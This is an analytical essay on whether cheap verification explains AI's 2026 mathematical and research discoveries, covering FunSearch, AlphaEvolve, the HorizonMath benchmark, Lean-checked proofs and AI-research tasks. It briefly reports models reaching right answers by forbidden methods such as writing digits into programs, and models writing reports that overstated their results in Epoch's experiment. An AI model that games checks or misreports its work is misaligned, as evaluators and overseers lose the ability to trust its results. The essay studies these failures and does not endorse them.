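By December 2026, AI systems had made enough discoveries to test the speed, stall and ceiling claims. A discovery is direct evidence for these claims only if the system used a verifier to choose which candidates to keep or improve. If a model works out a proof and someone translates it into Lean afterwards, the check shows that the proof is correct, but it didn't help the model find it.

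### Searches that climb a score

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presented FunSearch, one of the first systems to beat a published record on an open problem with a language model. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. There are 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. The model wrote short programs to build cap sets, and an evaluator ran each program and counted the lists. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, 16 more than the previous record.

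According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch needed millions of proposals. A computer can check the winning one in a fraction of a second. Any two lists determine the one list that would complete a forbidden set of three, so the computer only has to look up one list for each of 130,816 pairs.

Novikov and colleagues' system, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best-known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with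 Automatic Verification*, it rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

These results fit the speed claim well. Wei calls AlphaEvolve perhaps the greatest public example of exploiting easy verification. The scores also seem to guide the search, since Gupta and colleagues found that a run's early scores correlated strongly with its final score. But the problems were not a random sample. According to the study, AlphaEvolve is not a general-purpose solver and mainly suits problems where the goal is to build an object with good numerical properties. Its results therefore can't show how much worse it would do without a score. Matching a record is also weaker evidence than beating one, although a search can't beat a record that is already optimal.

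### One attempt at each of 113 checkable problems

Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, of which ten have known solutions and 103 were unsolved. They were chosen because their solutions are hard to find and quick to check. Each problem asks for an exact formula for a number, a construction that beats a published record, or an object that nobody has found. The table shows how five leading models did with one attempt at each problem. The last column counts answers that matched the right number but used a forbidden method, such as writing the digits into the program.

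| Model | Solved | Of these, previously unsolved | Right number, forbidden method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The successes were cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol Max wrote about 37,000 tokens per problem, which comes to roughly 640,000 tokens for each previously unsolved problem it solved. One of the six was a constant from physics, defined by an integral and known to be about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Max both found that it equals

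Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The published solution also derives it from standard identities, so it is more than a lucky fit to the digits.

All 103 unsolved problems have a quick check, yet the best model solved only 6% of them. This counts against a simple version of the speed claim, in which easy checking is enough. It is weaker evidence about search, because a single attempt measures the generator's success rate and leaves no set of candidates for the verifier to select from. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the problems and GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved six. The verifiers were the same for both, so any real improvement came from the generator, though both counts are small.

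The forbidden answers support the ceiling claim. If Wang and colleagues had checked only the digits, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex would have appeared to solve 60 problems instead of 10. A long search rewarded for matching digits would probably have found the forbidden methods first. Wang and colleagues used another language model to detect these methods and acknowledge that it sometimes makes mistakes.

None of the six new solutions came from the problems that ask for an undiscovered object. One such problem asks for three 10×10 grids of digits, with each digit appearing once in every row and column. Overlaying any two of the grids must produce all 100 ordered pairs of digits. A program can check three proposed grids immediately, but *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that problems of this kind are unsolvable if no such object exists. A formal proof could settle the question either way, although a benchmark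 that requires one fails a model that finds the right argument but can't formalise it.

### A small counterexample and an enormous one

The Jacobian conjecture is the clearest case of a famous problem with a very cheap check. It concerns functions made of polynomials, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its current form, a function can be reversed if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces it. The function turns the point (x, y, z) into a point with these three coordinates:

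- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that the function's Jacobian determinant is always −2, which an algebra program can confirm in moments. Arithmetic is enough to check that the points (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all go to (0, 2, 0), so the function has no inverse.

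The check would have been just as short in 1939, so easy checking did not make this discovery fast. Something else had to change, most likely the generator. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unsurprised by the result, says in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines, unlike people, can easily check them all. That can't be the whole explanation, because there are too many polynomials to check. Three polynomials in three variables with terms up to degree seven, as here, have 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 candidates. Fable must have had a way to avoid nearly all of them.

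The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is also a counterexample, but nobody can check it by inspection. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and any two of its corners are at most three edges apart. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether this distance is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a polytope in 2010 that exceeds this limit by about 5%. The polynomial version asks whether some fixed polynomial in the two numbers always limits the distance. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls organising a public collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the question.

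OpenAI released the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted it without reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts also passes on a chatbot's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could store its corners or measure the distances between them, so a system like AlphaEvolve, which builds candidates and scores them, could not have found this counterexample by testing polytopes. Lean instead checked a general argument about the whole family of polytopes. The written version of that argument is 57 pages long.

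In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of lattice-cryptography results by an internal Claude model. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers have based new encryption standards on lattice problems because they expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the keys are extremely large. The other three increase the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

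Nobody can test the attack by running it, because the quantum computers it needs don't exist. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough to break the smallest versions of the standards. People could therefore verify only the mathematical argument. The company released Lean versions of the main claims, according to the same article, and these made that verification exact.

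The resources used for these discoveries are mostly unknown. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance. Anthropic disclosed more about an earlier result, an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with one researcher working alongside the model.

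### Were the 2026 proofs found by search?

In the best-documented cases, a model reasoned its way to a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the exact check came later. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*.

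The proof also clearly came before its formalisation for Hadwiger's covering conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns how many smaller copies of a convex body, such as a ball or a cube, are needed to cover it. The best proven upper bound had been 14, until an experimental system based on Gemini 4 Carbon proved that eight are always enough. Inc. Russia reports that this system found the proof with minimal human intervention. A separate Gemini agent then formalised it in 13,663 lines of Lean.

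OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed the same order. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician shows how routine this has become. In July a colleague sent the mathematician a 12-page counterexample by a model called Sol. The mathematician declined to read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version, and four hours later the colleague replied that Claude Fable had formalised it.

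A problem about rearranging objects comes close to a controlled comparison. In 1965 D. H. Lehmer conjectured that swapping neighbours can take a row of partly identical objects through every arrangement once, apart from a few small detours. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, first proved this with AI help in about 150 pages. In September 2026 he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start from scratch, and within a few hours it had the two main ideas for a proof of under 30 pages. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) also reports that a similar attempt in March had produced nothing useful. Another system, Aristotle, later wrote the Lean version, according to Omroep Brabant's *TU/e-wiskundige lost zestig jaar oud probleem op met AI*. Lean was available in both March and September, so the newer model, and perhaps some luck, made the difference.

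The Hirsch and lattice results are among the biggest, but their published Lean versions don't establish whether the models used Lean while they worked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, may be an exception to the usual order. Alpöge released it in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean without a traditional proof, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. It is hard to imagine producing an argument that long without checking each part along the way. Even so, the direction came from Alpöge and not from Lean. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made the technical advances.

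Lean works very well as an evaluator when the route is already known. Working largely on its own, Claude formalised Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean only accepts or rejects, so it gives no hint of progress on one huge theorem. But once someone has divided the proof into thousands of small steps, the system can keep each accepted step as progress. On an open problem, nobody knows the right steps. *FrontierMath Erdős* tests that situation directly, and its success rate was only about 3%.

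Most of the well-documented proofs therefore support the argument only indirectly, though they may still have involved a great deal of informal checking. When GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, it was prompted to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Scientific American notes that having many AIs communicate is a known way to reduce false proofs. This resembles the self-checking that Lu and colleagues found in reasoning models' answers. If agents reject more of each other's bad arguments than good ones, an accuracy gap helps the search, even though the verifier is fallible and checking a long argument takes a lot of work.

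The proof of the KLS conjecture suggests that this kind of checking may not be enough, because unfinished ideas also need to be judged. The conjecture, from 1995, is about the best way to cut a high-dimensional shape in two. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang of Microsoft Research used AI agents to explore more than 100 approaches, but judged the intermediate results themselves and chose which to pursue. The agents helped to find a promising criterion, and the researchers saw that they could apply it repeatedly to sharpen their own estimate. Unattended runs with a similar total number of tokens failed, according to *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026). Lean could have checked a finished proof from either process, but there is no exact verifier for the unfinished ideas that the researchers judged. A few failed runs don't show that models can't judge such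 ideas themselves, and a stronger model might well have succeeded.

### Correct proofs that people don't understand

Lean checks only whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true. This makes mathematics a good place to look for the limit that an evaluator imposes. The mathematician James Maynard was excited by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced it, and he noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet. Verhoeff criticised the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, saying that hardly anyone knew the problems and that the write-ups were not very accessible.

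People have supplied much of the missing explanation. The mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof also wrote a companion paper to explain it, and people spent considerable time writing a readable account for the Hadwiger paper. This work was necessary because a verifier that accepts any valid proof does not reward a system for writing a clear one.

The ceiling claim doesn't apply to Claude's proof of Lehmer's conjecture, even though the proof seems to count against it, because Claude was not running a search steered by Lean. The proof was a fifth as long as the earlier one and used a simple idea: dividing the arrangements into blocks and connecting the blocks. Lean would have accepted the longer proof too. This suggests that a model can have useful preferences of its own, perhaps learned from the way people write mathematics, and that these can add value an exact checker doesn't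 measure.

### Research tasks with a measurable result

Outside mathematics, an experiment at Anthropic fits the speed claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Tests measured how much of each fault remained. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

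By contrast, results were poor on alignment work without such a measure. The models in *TASTE* were little better than chance at judging research proposals, and human graders rejected both papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. This contrast fits the argument, but the tasks also differed in difficulty, models and budget. The ceiling matters here too, since a method that reduces a measured fault in a small model may not make a large one trustworthy.

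*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a task on which AI models fell far short of a human method even though they could measure their results. Epoch asked the models to invent a better way to train AI and compared their results with a recent human method they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments to test their ideas, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

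A defender of the argument could reply that this task was measurable but expensive to measure. If each experiment costs $20, for example, $5,000 pays for only 250, whereas FunSearch could test millions of proposals. That is a fair defence of Wei's law, which requires fast checking. But the newer models already knew the idea and still fell short, which suggests that they also had trouble carrying it out or recognising how to improve it. The overstated reports also show that a good measurement doesn't help if the system misreports it and nobody checks the report.

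The results of the two experiments may also differ because the agents were held to different standards. The 28 researchers contributed ideas for a particular exercise, whereas Epoch chose a method that had already proved successful and came out of a much longer human search. An agent can beat the typical idea from a group of experts and still be far from the best idea in a whole field.

Theoretical physics challenges the argument in the opposite way, because models succeed there without an easy way to check their answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. As with the ninth Dedekind number, the obvious way to check such an answer is to redo the calculation. The generator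 was more reliable than its verifier on several problems, where graders first marked the model's answers wrong but it had correctly found errors in the human solutions.

This refutes the idea that AI does well only where checking is much easier than solving, but not the narrower stall claim that adding search yields little without a gap. With a success rate of 98%, a search needs 1.02 attempts on average and even a perfect verifier could raise accuracy by only two percentage points, so the generator doesn't need search. However, the calculations were well defined and experts had already solved them. On a harder calculation with a success rate of 10%, someone without the answer would face the problem the stall claim describes, with many conflicting answers and no easy way to choose between them.

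### Other explanations for the pattern

AI's discoveries have come mostly from mathematics, computer science and programming. Easy checking is one explanation, but these fields have other things in common.

Plentiful text may also explain some of AI's discoveries. Proofs and programs record nearly everything needed to reproduce them, so models can learn from them and reuse them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom assumed that earlier papers had strongly influenced the cycle double cover proof, and pointed out that the model generally starts by finding and reading everything related to a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* also reports the view that people could have solved such problems with more patience. The unit distance result fits this explanation too. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes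 how it applied constructions from number theory to a question in geometry. Few people know both subjects well, but a model can read about both. Wide reading can't establish which new combinations work, however, so text and checking may each contribute something different.

A second explanation is that these fields need no physical work, so a model can finish a proof or a calculation without waiting for a laboratory. *TheoPhysEval* supports this explanation over ease of checking, since its problems need only thought but are hard to check. *TASTE* is evidence against it, because the models were bad at judging research proposals, which also requires no laboratory.

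The third possibility is that training on checkable tasks builds skills that carry over to other work. A model rewarded for correct answers to millions of mathematics problems might learn to plan, test special cases and notice contradictions, then use those skills on a physics calculation that nobody can check quickly. This would explain both *TheoPhysEval* and the proofs that models found without Lean. It also partly defends Wei's law, which is mainly about training. If this explanation is right, ease of checking matters a great deal during training but is a poor guide to which problems the trained model can solve.

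Finally, checkable successes are easier to announce. Suppose AI produces 100 important results that a computer can check and 100 that usually take years to confirm. If 90 of the first group and five of the second are confirmed and announced within a month, checkable results make up about 95% of the announcements but only half of the discoveries. Developers also rarely disclose how many attempts failed. When OpenAI releases hundreds of results, readers don't learn how many problems its model tried.

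Announcements can also be wrong where checking seems easy. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom, who maintains the list of problems, didn't know about. The proofs were correct, but nobody had checked whether they were new, which Lean could not have done.

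A list of problems fixed in advance is less open to this bias. Kalai led public collaborations on two open problems, one in 2010 and one in 2015, and OpenAI's AI settled both problems on the same day in November 2026. Nobody chose these problems because AI had solved them. But there are only two, OpenAI may have picked them because they were well known, and both are in mathematics, so they can't show how well AI does in fields where checking is hard.

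The explanations make different predictions, and the comparisons below would help to separate them.

| Comparison | Result that favours cheap checking | Result that favours another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model tries the same open problems with and without Lean during the search | Lean raises the share solved | No difference, so reasoning does the work |
| Equally checkable problems with many or few related papers | Similar success on both | Far more success with many papers, so text matters more |
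| Problems that need only thought, with and without a quick check | Far more success with a quick check | Similar success, so avoiding physical work matters more |
| Two copies of a model, one trained without checkable tasks, on problems with no quick check | Similar success, so checking helps only where it is available | More success for the copy trained on checkable tasks, so skill carries over |
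| Every attempt, registered before it starts, in several fields | Checkable problems stay well ahead | The lead shrinks, so announcements created much of it |

Comparing success rates with and without Lean would be the most direct test, and outside researchers could run it. A reviewer would have to check the proofs written without Lean, or another system could formalise them afterwards. The 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* would be too few at the success rate measured there. If Lean doubled the rate from 3% to 6%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 750 independent attempts in each group. At $300 per attempt, that would cost about $450,000. The test would be much cheaper with a generator that solved 30% of the problems without Lean, because detecting a rise to 60% takes only about 40 attempts in each group.
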